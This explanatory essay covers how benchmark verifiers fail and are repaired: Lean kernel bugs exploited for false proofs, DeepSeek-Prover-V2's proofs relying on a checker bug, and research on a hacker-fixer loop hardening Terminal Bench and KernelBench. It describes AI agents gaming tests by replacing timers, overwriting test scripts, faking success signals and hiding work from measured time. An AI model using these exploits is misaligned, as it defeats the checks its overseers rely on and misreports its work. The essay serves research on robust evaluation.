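ProofNet, a benchmark of 371 undergraduate problems, improved more clearly. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) found and corrected mistakes in 118 entries of its Lean 4 versions, or 31.8%. Certified defects fell from five to one. Provers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested also scored lower on the corrected version, as you'd expect if some of the old statements were too easy.

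Repairs can also raise scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements from four datasets by hand. Two provers had solved none of the originals; one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. A benchmark can contain both unprovable and trivially provable statements, so an overall score that stays stable after repairs doesn't mean the original statements were correct.

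The checks found 398 certified defects across 13 versions of five benchmarks. Exactly half came from one benchmark's use of axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof and that a prover could cite. The same defect can appear in several versions, so the total may count some mistakes more than once.

### When the checker accepts a non-proof

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also exploited a bug in the checking software. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a certain combination of a proof-search command and a type error made Lean drop a theorem without printing any error or warning. A grader that only looked for error messages would count the theorem as proved. At least three of the model's claimed proofs relied on the bug, one for miniF2F and two for PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems.

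The original Lean Zulip report pointed out that DeepSeek could have caught all three by checking whether Lean had stored the theorem. The effect on the miniF2F score was probably small. In a Lean Zulip thread (2025), Jason Rute expected the score to change by one solution, but asked DeepSeek to recheck every proof.

Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0, but graders still needed a better way to decide what counted as a proof. Rute asked on Lean Zulip for a checker that people could trust with AI-generated proofs and prize claims. One such tool, SafeVerify, compares the submitted theorem with a reference statement, rechecks the proof with the kernel and checks its axioms, according to a later Lean Zulip discussion, so the result no longer depends on whether an error message appears.

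Another tool, comparator, comes from the organisation that develops Lean. It runs the submission in a sandbox. According to comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, its guarantee depends on the kernel being correct. If the user also runs nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, only one of the two needs to be correct.

In January 2026, Lean Zulip users discussed a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had passed SafeVerify and an older tool, lean4checker. A series of kernel repairs followed.

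| Lean release in 2026 | What the developers repaired | Effect on stricter checking |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Hostile code running alongside the kernel could make it accept a false proof | comparator was safe |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | The kernel left some parts of type definitions unchecked | comparator was not safe; nanoda didn't have this bug |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | Several more bugs, plus extra checks | At least one more bug affected comparator, unless the user also ran nanoda |
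| 4.34.0, 14 September | Three more ways to prove a contradiction | nanoda also accepted one of the false proofs |

Patrick Hulin found the first of these bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean (2026). Running two checkers helps a lot, but the second bug is more worrying because nanoda had an unrelated bug at about the same time. Ramana Kumar showed the developers that one proof could exploit both, according to Lean's release notes. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* adds that a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, had passed a week-old version of nanoda.

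Lean's August notes list each repair and whether it affected comparator. In September, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three further problems he had found using the company's internal models. The developers did more than block his examples. In one case, the kernel's cache of terms it had found equal made later results depend on the order of earlier comparisons, and an OpenAI agent turned this into two exploits. The developers replaced the cache with one whose results depend only on the two terms compared. In another case, they corrected a faulty test and then had to correct a copy of it elsewhere in the kernel.

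These problems require deliberately constructed input, according to Lean's September notes, so they are no reason to distrust a mathematician's own proofs. But they matter a great deal for a prover that earns a reward whenever the checker accepts a proof.

Software outside the kernel also matters. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function for extracting part of a text whose logical definition and compiled program disagreed. For an extremely large starting position, the definition gave an empty piece and the compiled program gave the whole text. A proof that used both results could derive a contradiction, and from that Fermat's Last Theorem.

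The Lean team merged a fix for the function's unsafe use of memory about three hours after the report. The two results still disagreed, and that wasn't fixed until the fifth day. A strict grader would have rejected the proof anyway, because trusting compiled code adds an axiom to Lean's list of what the proof depends on. *Formal Conjectures* allows only three standard axioms, and this isn't one of them.

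Past exploits can also help other checkers. Lean Kernel Arena runs many checkers on a shared set of tests, some of which contain proofs that the checkers must reject.

### Testing a statement before anyone proves it

The simplest way to catch many bad statements early is to exhibit an object that meets the hypotheses. For the theorem about smallest periods, the author would try a, b, c, a, b, c, … and get stuck at k = 0, which reveals the mistake. Vacuity checks serve the same purpose in temporal logic.

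The next step is to prove consequences that should hold. If the definition of "all coefficients odd" is right, x + 1 must satisfy it. The proof fails under the faulty definition because the coefficient of x² is 0, which is even. The *Formal Conjectures* collection has 2,144 small tests of this kind and proofs of 98% of them.

Trying to prove the negation catches statements that are accidentally false. In the example with M and N, the number 2 is in M but not in the faulty N, so Lean can disprove the claim at once. But this test can't catch contradictory hypotheses, because they make the statement vacuously true and its negation unprovable.

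Epoch AI has built a benchmark in which a model must prove either a conjecture or its negation. A model can get credit for disproving a statement that is false only because of a typing mistake, so somebody still has to read the statement when a result comes in. *Formal Conjectures* requires manual inspection whenever a system settles one of its open problems.

These tests would all miss 2⁶ + 6² = 100. To catch that, someone has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. Language models can help, but they raise many false alarms. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

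Choosing simpler subject matter also reduces the risk. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses conjectures about integer sequences, which mostly need only whole numbers and elementary operations, so there are fewer complicated definitions to get wrong. (Subtraction in the natural numbers is still a danger.)

### Contracts that wrong programs satisfy

A program contract has the same weakness as a theorem statement. A language model that writes both the program and the contract can choose a contract that is easy to prove. Bursuc and colleagues found that even a contract supplied with the task can be too weak.

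The most direct way to test a contract is to check whether deliberately wrong programs meet it. The table shows which programs meet each of four possible contracts for returning the largest number in a non-empty list.

| Program returns | At least as large as every element | An element of the list | Both | Both, assuming the list is in ascending order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest element plus 1 | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
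| First element | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Last element | rejects | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Largest element | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The first two contracts constrain the output too little, and combining them solves the problem. The last contract constrains the output correctly but covers too few inputs. A program can satisfy it by returning the last element, because the contract excludes every list on which that would be wrong.

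A developer can use the results to filter contracts or to strengthen them. Filtering discards any contract that accepts a wrong program, which takes little work but loses tasks whose contracts might need only one more clause. Strengthening uses the wrong program to find the missing clause. For example, if a program that returns the largest element plus 1 passes, the contract needs to require that the result be in the list. The developer then reruns all the programs, including the right one.

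Lahiri's work on contracts written by language models also explores putting a specific input and output into the contract and using an automated solver to check whether the contract allows that pair. For the input [3,1,2], the contract should allow 3 and reject 4. The solver can do this before anyone has written the program, but someone still has to supply the correct outputs.

A poor choice of tests can hide a gap, as with the sorting specification. If the table included only the first two wrong programs, the contract that assumes a sorted list would do as well as the correct one.

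The correct programs used to test a contract also need some variety. If the task is to return the position of the largest element in a list, the first and third positions are both right for [3,1,3]. A language model that writes the contract from a program that always returns the first may require the first, and testing the contract with only that program won't show that it is too strict.

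## Test programs hardened by automated attack and repair

Testing a contract against wrong programs works only if someone thinks of suitable wrong programs. Language models can now do this for verifiers, and they can also write the repairs. In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues published the *hacker-fixer loop*, which divides the work among three language-model agents.

- The hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task.
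- The fixer changes the verifier so that the hacker's exploit stops working.
- The solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails against the changed verifier, the loop discards the change and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

The hacker gets three attempts per iteration and can study why its earlier ones failed. If all three fail, the loop stops. Otherwise, the hacker attacks the repaired verifier next, for up to ten rounds. The fixer can also report that a supposed exploit was an honest solution, which leaves the verifier unchanged.

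Benchmark maintainers have mostly made such repairs by hand, after someone reported a problem. Terminal Bench is a widely used set of tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing a program, that agents carry out by typing commands. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), version 2.1 revised 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks after a community review.

### Three counts from the same hacks

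The loop grew out of the audit of five benchmarks mentioned earlier, which Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Terminal Wrench*. They ran over 40,000 trials with three models and were left with 395 candidate tasks. After more trials on these and some checking by hand, they confirmed 331 as hackable.

*Terminal Wrench* shares several authors with the June and October papers and reports the same 3,632 hacks, but the three papers differ on how many tasks the hacks came from.

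| Paper | Tasks examined | Hackable tasks | From SETA | From the other four benchmarks | Terminal Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April | 1,860 | 331 | 241 | 90 | 14 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June | 1,968 | 323 | 238 | 85 | 13 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October | 1,860 | 409 | 238 | 171 | 47 |

The five benchmarks list 1,968 tasks, but Terminal Bench 2.0 shares 88 with the original Terminal Bench, and another benchmark shares 20 with it, which leaves 1,860 distinct tasks. The June paper removed duplicates from its count of hackable tasks but not from its total, so the 16% hackable rate it reports should be about 17%.

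The numbers of hackable tasks are harder to explain, and Zeng and colleagues give no reason for the increase. The count for SETA, a large set of automatically generated tasks, is the same in June and October, so all 86 extra tasks come from the other benchmarks. In April the 3,632 hacks came from 331 tasks. The same hacks can't also come from 409 tasks unless the researchers changed how they count tasks or made a mistake. The October figure is even higher than the 395 candidates left before the final round of confirmation. Until somebody explains the increase, the April count is the safest to use, because its paper describes how the researchers got it.

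Any such count also depends on which models attack. In the later trials, Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to cheat, but it solved the task honestly 1,027 times and cheated 1,119 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated 1,495 times and solved the task honestly only 38 times. An audit that relied on Opus alone might therefore have missed some gaps that Opus was able to exploit.

The hacks also vary in seriousness. The dataset keeps "non-serious" hacks in the same folder as serious exploits, according to its documentation, quoted in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026). The most common type, with 2,243 cases, was a solution that passed every test but contained no real logic.

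### One KernelBench verifier, iteration by iteration

KernelBench requires programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). Each program must compute the same result as a reference program written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, but faster. The verifier compares the outputs, measures the running times and reports the speed-up as the score. A well-known exploit replaces Python's timer with a function that always returns zero, which makes the program look infinitely fast.

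Zhong and colleagues strengthened their loop by letting the hacker read the verifier's code for most of the run and letting fixers working on different tasks share general repairs through a common pool.

Access to the code helped the hacker on task 046. The score is the reference program's time divided by the submission's time, so slowing down the reference also raises the score. The hacker found the reference program in memory and gave it pointless extra work, which produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. None of the 49 attempts without access to the code used this trick, although it doesn't strictly require access.

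Gemini 3 Flash was both hacker and fixer. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, were the held-out attackers, and neither could read the verifier. The researchers tested these attackers on task 001, matrix multiplication, because all tasks at this level of KernelBench use the same verifier. An attack counted as successful if it passed the correctness check with a reported speed-up of at least 12 times.

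The loop's repairs rejected too much, so the researchers later had two of the defences relaxed. They report results with and without this change. The table gives the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made 49 attacks without hints and 49 honest attempts.

| Version | Successful attacks, raw | Honest passes, raw | Successful attacks, relaxed | Honest passes, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original verifier | 76% | 98% | – | – |
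| Iteration 2 | – | – | 2% | 98% |
| Iteration 5 | 0% | 0% | 61% | 98% |
| Iteration 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Iteration 11 | 0% | 94% | 0% | 98% |
| Iteration 13 (final) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

With the relaxation, the attack success rate fell from 76% to 2%, rose to 61% at iteration 5 and then dropped to zero. The raw results help explain the rise. At iteration 5 the raw verifier stopped all 49 attacks, but it also rejected every honest solution. The relaxation let honest solutions through again, along with most of the attacks, which the verifier had stopped only by being too strict. By iteration 8 the loop had added better defences, and the same relaxation restored the honest solutions without letting any attacks through.

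The raw verifier at iteration 5 rejected all 50 of Opus 4.7's honest solutions but passed 15% of its attacks when Opus had hints about known exploits. The jump to 61% happened only with Gemini. Opus without hints stayed at 2% against the relaxed version, so a tester with only Opus would have seen no sign of trouble.

### Restoring the honest solutions

The excessive strictness went unnoticed because the KernelBench run had no real solver, only the single reference solution mentioned earlier.

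One of the two offending defences disabled Python's tools for inspecting a running program. Exploits use these tools to find the verifier's variables, but PyTorch's standard function for compiling custom GPU code also needs them, and the task instructions recommend that function.

The other defence ran every timed trial in a new thread, to stop submissions from finishing work in the background while the clock was stopped. This broke programs that open their own connection to Nvidia's matrix library, because a connection opened in one thread isn't valid in the next. Opus often writes such programs, while Gemini usually doesn't. At iteration 11, after the loop had partly corrected the inspection defence, 94% of Gemini's honest solutions passed but only 22% of Opus's.

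To relax the final verifier, the researchers showed the Gemini 3 Flash fixer the verifier and an honest program it had rejected, and asked for the smallest edit that would let the program pass. A maintainer would do much the same by hand after a complaint. The fixer removed both defences in one call, without seeing the list of known exploits. The researchers then made the same edit to the earlier versions. Honest pass rates from iteration 8 onwards rose to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus, and the attack success rate stayed at zero.

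The edit was automatic, but somebody first had to notice that honest programs were failing. The raw attack figures did not show this, because a verifier that rejects every submission has an attack success rate of 0%.

The loop itself produced the temporary recovery at iteration 11. After importing new defences from the pool, the fixer tried them on an honest-style program of its own, saw the program fail and narrowed the defence responsible. Over the next two iterations, it reimported the broad version from other tasks, whose fixers had not run this test, and the honest pass rate returned to zero.

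Much of the improvement also came from the shared pool, which collected 171 changes from 45 tasks. The final verifier for task 001 contains 15 of these changes, all from 13 other tasks. Sharing saves each fixer from rediscovering the same repair, but it spreads bad repairs just as efficiently.

### When the loop stops too early

Zhong and colleagues also ran the loop without either of its two advantages. The hacker stopped finding new attacks after two iterations, and the loop classified the verifier as robust. Opus 4.7 then succeeded in 61% of its attacks without hints, the same rate as against the original verifier. Gemini's rate fell from 76% to 20%.

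Having either advantage alone was much better than having neither. With the pool but no access to the code, the final rates were 0% for Gemini and 6% for Opus. With access but no pool, both rates were 0%, although 2% of Gemini's hinted attacks still worked.

For all the KernelBench results, the researchers collected one set of attack programs and ran it against every version of the verifier. They argue that this is fair because the attackers couldn't see the verifier and got no feedback from it, so they would have written the same programs whichever version was in place. That argument holds for a single evaluation but less well for reinforcement learning, because the model can infer some of what the verifier accepts from its rewards, even though it never reads the verifier.

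### The first Terminal Bench results

On Terminal Bench, the loop included a proper solver, also Gemini 3 Flash. The tasks vary more than those in KernelBench, and the results were weaker. Over 77 tasks, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks fell from 39.2% to 16.7% without hints. With hints about eight published exploits, it fell only from about 50% to 39%.

A language model acting as judge classified 10% of the successful "attacks" as honest. Excluding these, the success rate for attacks without hints fell from 31.5% to 12.7%, a similar improvement.

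Honest passes also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. Zhong and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 1% of the time, but the calculation treats three attempts at the same task as independent. If a task counts as solved when any attempt passes, the rate fell from 84.4% to 74.0%, and the evidence is weaker (p = 0.11). Still, the fall is about ten points by either measure, and at least one cause is clear. On a task about debugging logistic regression, a statistical method, agents had cheated by faking the signal that the calculation had finished. The fixer added a check that compares the program's gradients with a reference. The check stops the fakes, but it also rejects programs that add regularisation, a common and legitimate change to the formula.

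Comparing different forms of the loop shows the same tension. The starting figures below combine three runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Form of the loop | Attacks without hints | Attacks with hints | Honest passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original verifiers | 42.3% | 51.6% | 79.2% |
| Shared pool, no access to the code | 22.3% | 56.2% | 77.0% |
| Access to the code, no pool | 24.0% | 45.9% | 72.6% |
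| Both | 16.9% | 39.5% | 64.8% |

The form that stopped the most attacks also rejected the most honest work. Without access to the code, the loop seems to have made the verifiers slightly easier to attack with the published exploits. The increase is clearer, from 42.9% to 50.7%, after the judge removes honest solutions. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the fixer didn't defend against these exploits because the hacker never tried any like them, and that the fixer's other repairs added scripts the exploits could hijack.

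Some tasks had a gap that no change to the tests could close. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. The task runs in a container, which is similar to a virtual machine. Secure and ordinary deletion look identical from inside the container, so the verifier cannot check which one the agent used.

### Grading in a separate sandbox

In these Terminal Bench tasks, the tests run in the same container that the agent worked in. All eight published exploits take advantage of this. Most replace a program that the tests rely on, such as Python or the command shell, with one that reports success. Another leaves a background process running that waits for the test script to appear and then overwrites it. After hardening, the background process still succeeded in 72.9% of attempts, down from 87.3%.

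Zeng and colleagues, who include all six people who wrote the June paper, changed this arrangement in October. Their method grades the work in a new sandbox the agent has never touched. It copies in only the files the task asks the agent to produce, so replacing Python in the agent's container no longer affects the tests.

To find out which files the tests need, the method runs the reference solution and records what it changes. The first list is deliberately broad and usually includes the whole working folder. During the loop, the fixer can shorten the list as well as change the tests. Shortening the list matters because an attacker can still put something harmful in a file that the sandbox accepts.

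A repair then has to pass three checks: a review by a model, a replay of stored honest solutions and an attempt by a new solver. The model blocks repairs that hide the tests, replace real checks with empty ones or require more numerical precision than the benchmark does. The stored solutions initially consist of the reference solution and earlier successful attempts. The system adds the new solver's solution to them if it passes and can be replayed.

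The pytorch-model-cli task, in which a solver writes an image classifier that runs from the command line, shows why testing a fix on stored solutions isn't enough. The fixer cut the list of files sent to the sandbox down to the expected outputs, and all 11 stored solutions passed. The new solver then wrote a classifier that needed one more file, and it failed because that file wasn't on the list. The fixer added the file and kept its other defences. The 11 stored solutions and another new attempt all passed.

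### Astropy: a new exploit after each repair

In another task, the agent has to correct a calculation in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. The sandbox alone didn't protect this task because the agent's whole working folder was copied over, including the tests, so an agent could submit tests that always passed.

1. The fixer restricted the transfer to the file that needed correcting and added tests of its own. The hacker's new file switched off the function from NumPy, a numerical library, that the tests used to compare results.
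2. The fixer wrote its own comparison function. The hacker's file traced which code was calling it and overwrote that function too.
3. The fixer put the comparisons directly into the tests, so there was no separate function left to overwrite. The hacker made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests and ended the program early.
4. Further repairs checked the answers independently and required every test to run to the end.

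The exploits look different but have a common cause. The verifier has to run the corrected file to test it, and code that runs alongside the tests can interfere with them. Replacing NumPy's function dealt with only one way of interfering. The later repairs relied less on anything the submitted file could alter.

In the final evaluation, Claude Opus 5 could read the verifier and attacked it three times without success.

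### Results on 102 Terminal Bench tasks

GPT-5.6 Luna was both the hacker and the fixer for the Terminal Bench tasks, and Opus 5 was one of three stronger held-out attackers. Each attacker made three attempts per task under each condition. The table shows the results for Opus 5.

| Version | Honest passes | Attacks without access to the code | The same, with published hints | Attacks with access to the code |
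|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Iteration 2 | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| Iteration 5 | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| Iteration 10 | 91.5% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| Iteration 15 (final) | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Against attackers who couldn't read the verifier, the sandbox produced about two-thirds of the improvement before the loop had made any repairs. The sandbox hardly affected attackers who could read the verifier, because they could look for weaknesses in how the tests judged the submitted files. Almost all the progress against them came from the loop. The gains got smaller after the second iteration, but each version did better than the previous one.

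The fall in honest passes is about six attempts out of 306, and the share of tasks that Opus 5 solved at least once rose from 96.1% to 98.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest passes fell from 80.7% to 79.1%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 90.5% to 92.5%. These results are much better than the 11-point loss in June, although the two studies used different tasks and models.

Once the sandbox was in place, published hints lowered Opus 5's attack success rate from 30.1% to 18.3%. The hints describe ways to replace tools in the agent's container. The sandbox had made these methods useless, so the hints probably misdirected the attacker. A low success rate for old exploits is therefore poor evidence that a verifier can withstand new ones.

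The 102 tasks weren't a random sample either. They were all tasks that Luna could both solve and hack. When a task is too hard for Luna, there is no honest solution from Luna to check a repair against, so the results don't cover the harder tasks on which a stronger model might be most likely to cheat.

### One repair or many

Zeng and colleagues compared the loop with a one-time repair. They collected up to 15 successful attacks on the sandboxed version of each task, allowing 45 attempts, and gave them all to the fixer at once. They tested this repair both with and without requiring it to pass the three checks.

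| Method | Honest passes | Attacks without access | Attacks with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair, with checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| One repair, without checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Repeated repair, with checks | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Repeated repair stopped more attacks than either variant and rejected far fewer honest solutions than the unchecked one. The Astropy task suggests why. The one-time repair added tests but still used NumPy's comparison function, and Opus 5 beat it in all three attempts. The attacks collected at the start could replace the tests themselves, so switching off that function became worthwhile only after the first repair.

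The comparison is less clean because the loop cost about $1.45 in model calls per task, while the one-time repair cost $0.24. With the same budget, the one-time method could have collected more attacks or tried more repairs. The loop's results after two iterations partly address this concern, since they were already better than those of the checked one-time repair, at 18.3% without access and 76.8% with it. But the paper doesn't report the cost of those two iterations separately.

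### What happens without each part

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time and hardened the tasks again. These are the final figures, again for Opus 5.

| Part removed | Honest passes | Attacks without access | With published hints | Attacks with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Hacker's access to the code | 93.8% | 25.8% | 15.7% | 91.2% |
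| Fixer's control over the list of files | 93.8% | 24.2% | 14.1% | 86.6% |
| Separate sandbox | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Replay of stored solutions | 87.6% | 9.5% | 4.9% | 65.7% |
| New solver | 91.5% | 9.8% | 5.2% | 73.2% |
| Review of the repair | 93.5% | 13.7% | 7.8% | 66.3% |
| All three checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

The sandbox is the clearest evidence for repairing a whole exploit class. Without it, 15 iterations of repairs reduced attacks with published hints from 95.4% to 82.0%. The sandbox alone, without any repairs, reduced them to 18.3%. It moved the tests out of the container that the attacker controls, which made most of the patches unnecessary.

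When the hacker couldn't see the verifier's code, extra iterations soon achieved almost nothing, because it couldn't find the remaining exploits. Attacks by Opus 5, a stronger model that also couldn't see the code, succeeded 26.8% of the time after two iterations and 25.8% after fifteen. Giving the hacker the code made up for some of its lack of skill, and the resulting repairs also worked against the stronger attacker, which still didn't have it.

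Removing all three checks reduced honest passes by 20 points, with most of the drop coming within two iterations. It also produced the lowest attack success rates in the table, because rejecting more submissions of every kind stops some attacks. Removing one check at a time did much less harm. Only removing replay noticeably reduced honest passes, by 3.6 points, which suggests that the checks largely catch the same bad repairs. Oddly, removing the new solver made attacks with access more successful. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because hardening the same task twice won't produce the same repairs.

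### Attackers who can read the verifier

The "0%" that Zhong and colleagues reported for KernelBench applies to attackers who couldn't read the verifier. In October, Zeng and colleagues hardened 53 KernelBench tasks, this time with GPT-5.6 Terra as hacker and fixer, and tested attackers with and without access to the verifier. An attack counted only if the reported speed-up was at least 10 times.

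| Attacker | No access, original | No access, hardened | Access, original | Access, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% | 0% | 98.1% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% | 0% | 95.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% | 44.0% |

Opus 5 never beat the hardened verifiers without access, but it beat them in 81.1% of its attempts when it had access. At least one of its three attempts succeeded on 88.7% of the tasks. These aren't the verifiers from June, so the 81.1% doesn't measure how the June verifiers would have done. But it does show that a verifier with an attack success rate of zero can still have a large gap that its attackers haven't found.

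Task 048, one of the 53, is to find a faster way to average the numbers in a large array. The loop made five repairs.

| Exploit | Repair |
|---|---|
| Overwrite the saved correct answers with zeros, then return zeros | Accept only the solution file from the agent |
| Read the saved correct answers and return them | Run the submission before the reference program saves any answers |
| Alter the reference program | Run the submission with fewer permissions and protect the reference |
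| Give correct answers when tested and zeros when timed | Check the answer in every timed run |
| Calculate the answer once and reuse it | Use new input for every run |

All five repairs passed the honest-solution checks. After the hacker's next three attempts failed, the loop stopped and marked the task as robust. Opus 5 then found another exploit. Its program did the averaging on the CPU and gave the GPU only tiny jobs, and the verifier measured only GPU time.

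The last three exploits in this history, including the one by Opus 5, all keep work out of the time that the verifier measures. The fixer blocked two ways of doing this. Requiring the clock to cover all the work between receiving the input and returning the answer would describe the intent more directly, but that is harder to measure reliably because the submission and the timer then have to share a machine.

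A SETA task had a better outcome. It asks the agent to repair a program that shuts down other processes, first by requesting that they stop and then by force. The hacker faked the log messages that the tests looked for, then rewrote the process that was meant to ignore the request so that it would stop, then started impostor processes, and finally generated replacement scripts that imitated the real ones. The fixer first replaced the log checks with direct observation of the processes. Its last repair ran the submission as a user who couldn't modify the original scripts. With access to the verifier, Opus 5 hacked the task in all three attempts before the repairs and in none of three afterwards, while its honest solutions passed every time.

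That outcome wasn't typical of SETA. Over 155 tasks, Opus 5's success rate fell from 98.9% to 74.2% with access and from 90.1% to 35.1% without it. Its honest passes fell from 95.3% to 90.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell further, from 92.5% to 84.5%.

Before hardening, Opus 5 hacked 295 tasks across all three benchmarks without access to the verifier. After hardening, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them. Three failures are limited evidence about any single task, since an attack that works one time in five will fail three times in a row about half the time.

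The figures for attackers with access to the tests matter more where agents can see those tests. Zhong and colleagues defend mainly against an agent that sees only the task and its working environment, which is the usual situation in training and evaluation. But Bercovich and colleagues took their tasks from public benchmarks, which include their tests. An agent that can look up the benchmark online, or learned its contents during training, may be closer to the attacker with access.

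## Regulations amended after loopholes were used

Governments publish their laws, so anyone looking for a loophole can read the rules, the kind of access that made Claude Opus 5 so hard to stop in the verifier tests. Laws also rely heavily on conditions that an official can check, such as a date, an amount or a form filed on time. Companies with enough money at stake look for ways to meet these conditions while defeating the law's purpose, and legislators amend the law when enough people complain. This cycle can take decades, but it leaves a dated public record of what people did, what the amendment changed and what they did next.

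The history of US law on generic drugs, the cheaper copies of brand-name drugs, is particularly well documented. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 let generic makers rely on the original manufacturer's safety data and gave brand-name companies some protection in return. In 2002 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, reviewed the Act's effects in *Generic Drug Entry Prior to Patent Expiration*. The review credits the Act with raising generics' share of prescriptions from 19% to more than 47%, but warns that companies could exploit two of the Act's provisions.

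### Repeated 30-month stays

A brand-name company lists its patents with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A generic maker that wants to sell before the patents expire has to declare that they are invalid or that its product doesn't infringe them. If the brand-name company sues within 45 days, the FDA can't approve the generic for 30 months, unless a court rules against the patent or the patent expires sooner.

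The original Act didn't limit the number of these stays. A company could list another patent after the generic maker had applied, which forced the generic maker to make a new declaration. The company could then sue again and get another 30-month stay.

The FTC looked at 104 drugs whose patents generic makers had challenged between 1992 and 2000. Brand-name companies had obtained extra stays for eight of them, which added 4 to 40 months of delay. Courts had ruled on the later patents in four of the eight cases, and each time found the patent invalid or not infringed. The first 30-month stay was much less of a problem because most of it overlapped with the FDA's usual approval time. Even when nobody sued, the FDA took an average of 25.5 months to approve a generic that challenged a patent.

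*The Hatch-Waxman Act* (Schacht and Thomas, 2004) reports the argument that the law didn't need repair because these were isolated cases, since 94% of generic applications raised no patent issue. That figure was correct, but the FTC's 104 drugs included some of the best-selling ones, such as Prozac and Zantac. In December 2003, Congress limited brand-name companies to one stay per generic application, and allowed it only for patents they had listed before the generic maker applied.

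This ended the practice. The limit applies to the number of stays, whichever patents they are based on, so a company can't get around it by finding another patent. A company can still get one stay from a patent that doesn't belong on the list if it lists the patent early enough, and the FDA said it lacked the expertise to check whether patents belonged there. The 2003 law therefore also let a generic maker ask for such a patent to be removed once the brand-name company had sued.

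Schacht and Thomas thought companies might respond by listing fewer patents, because late listings no longer triggered a stay, and that some might wait to sue until a generic was about to go on sale. That would move part of the delay into ordinary litigation. Such a lawsuit doesn't automatically stop the FDA from approving a generic, so the company would have to persuade a judge to keep it off the market.

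### Paying a rival to wait

The Act's other weak point was that it rewarded the first generic maker to challenge a patent with 180 days during which the FDA would approve no other generic. The period began when that company started selling or when a court ruled against the patent. If the company settled and stayed off the market, the period might never begin, and every later generic had to wait. In the FTC's study, 14 of 20 final settlements could have delayed the start of the period in this way.

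The U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013) explains why a brand-name company might pay for such a settlement. Suppose a patent brings in an extra $50 million a year and has ten years left. If the challenger wins in court, the company loses $500 million, most of which goes to consumers through lower prices. If the two companies settle and keep the generic off the market, they can share that money. Generic makers had won 73% of the decided cases in the FTC's study.

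The 2003 law made the first challenger forfeit its 180 days in certain circumstances, such as failing to start selling in time. It also required companies to send their settlements to the FTC and the Department of Justice. Schacht and Thomas expected both changes to make payments from brand-name companies to generic makers less likely. According to the FTC, none of the final settlements in 2004 included such a payment, but 40–50% of those in the 2006 and 2007 fiscal years did.

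The amendment made it harder to block the other generics but didn't ban the payments. Later challengers can't earn the 180 days of exclusivity, even if the first one forfeits them, and they may face a 30-month stay of their own. Paying off the first challenger therefore still removes the company with the most to gain from challenging the patent.

Court decisions better explain the timing of the increase. In 2005, some courts largely exempted these payments from competition law, provided that the settlement kept the generic off the market no longer than the patent could have. This made the payments less risky for companies, even though Congress hadn't changed the Act. A history of how a law was refined therefore has to include court decisions as well as amendments.

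*Actavis* concerned AndroGel, a testosterone gel made by Solvay. Solvay agreed to pay the generic maker Actavis an estimated $19–30 million a year for nine years. Actavis agreed to stay off the market until August 2015 and to promote AndroGel to doctors. The companies said the money was for services such as this promotion, but the FTC considered those services nearly worthless.

The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the FTC could sue, but refused to presume that all such payments are illegal. Lower courts have to examine each one, and a company can defend a payment as reflecting the legal costs it saved or a fair price for services. A large payment with no such explanation suggests that the company doubts its own patent, so a court doesn't normally have to decide whether the patent is valid.

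The FTC counted 40 settlements with potentially unlawful payments in the 2012 fiscal year and 21 in 2014, the first full year after the ruling. The two most commonly challenged kinds of payment were side deals like Solvay's and promises by the brand-name company not to sell a generic version of its own drug. By 2016 both had almost disappeared, and only one of that year's 232 final settlements contained either.

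But 29 payments covered legal costs, more than twice as many as in any earlier year. Each was $7 million or less, an amount the FTC's own settlements with companies often allowed. Seventeen settlements contained terms that might have been disguised payments, such as a royalty that fell if the brand-name company launched its own generic.

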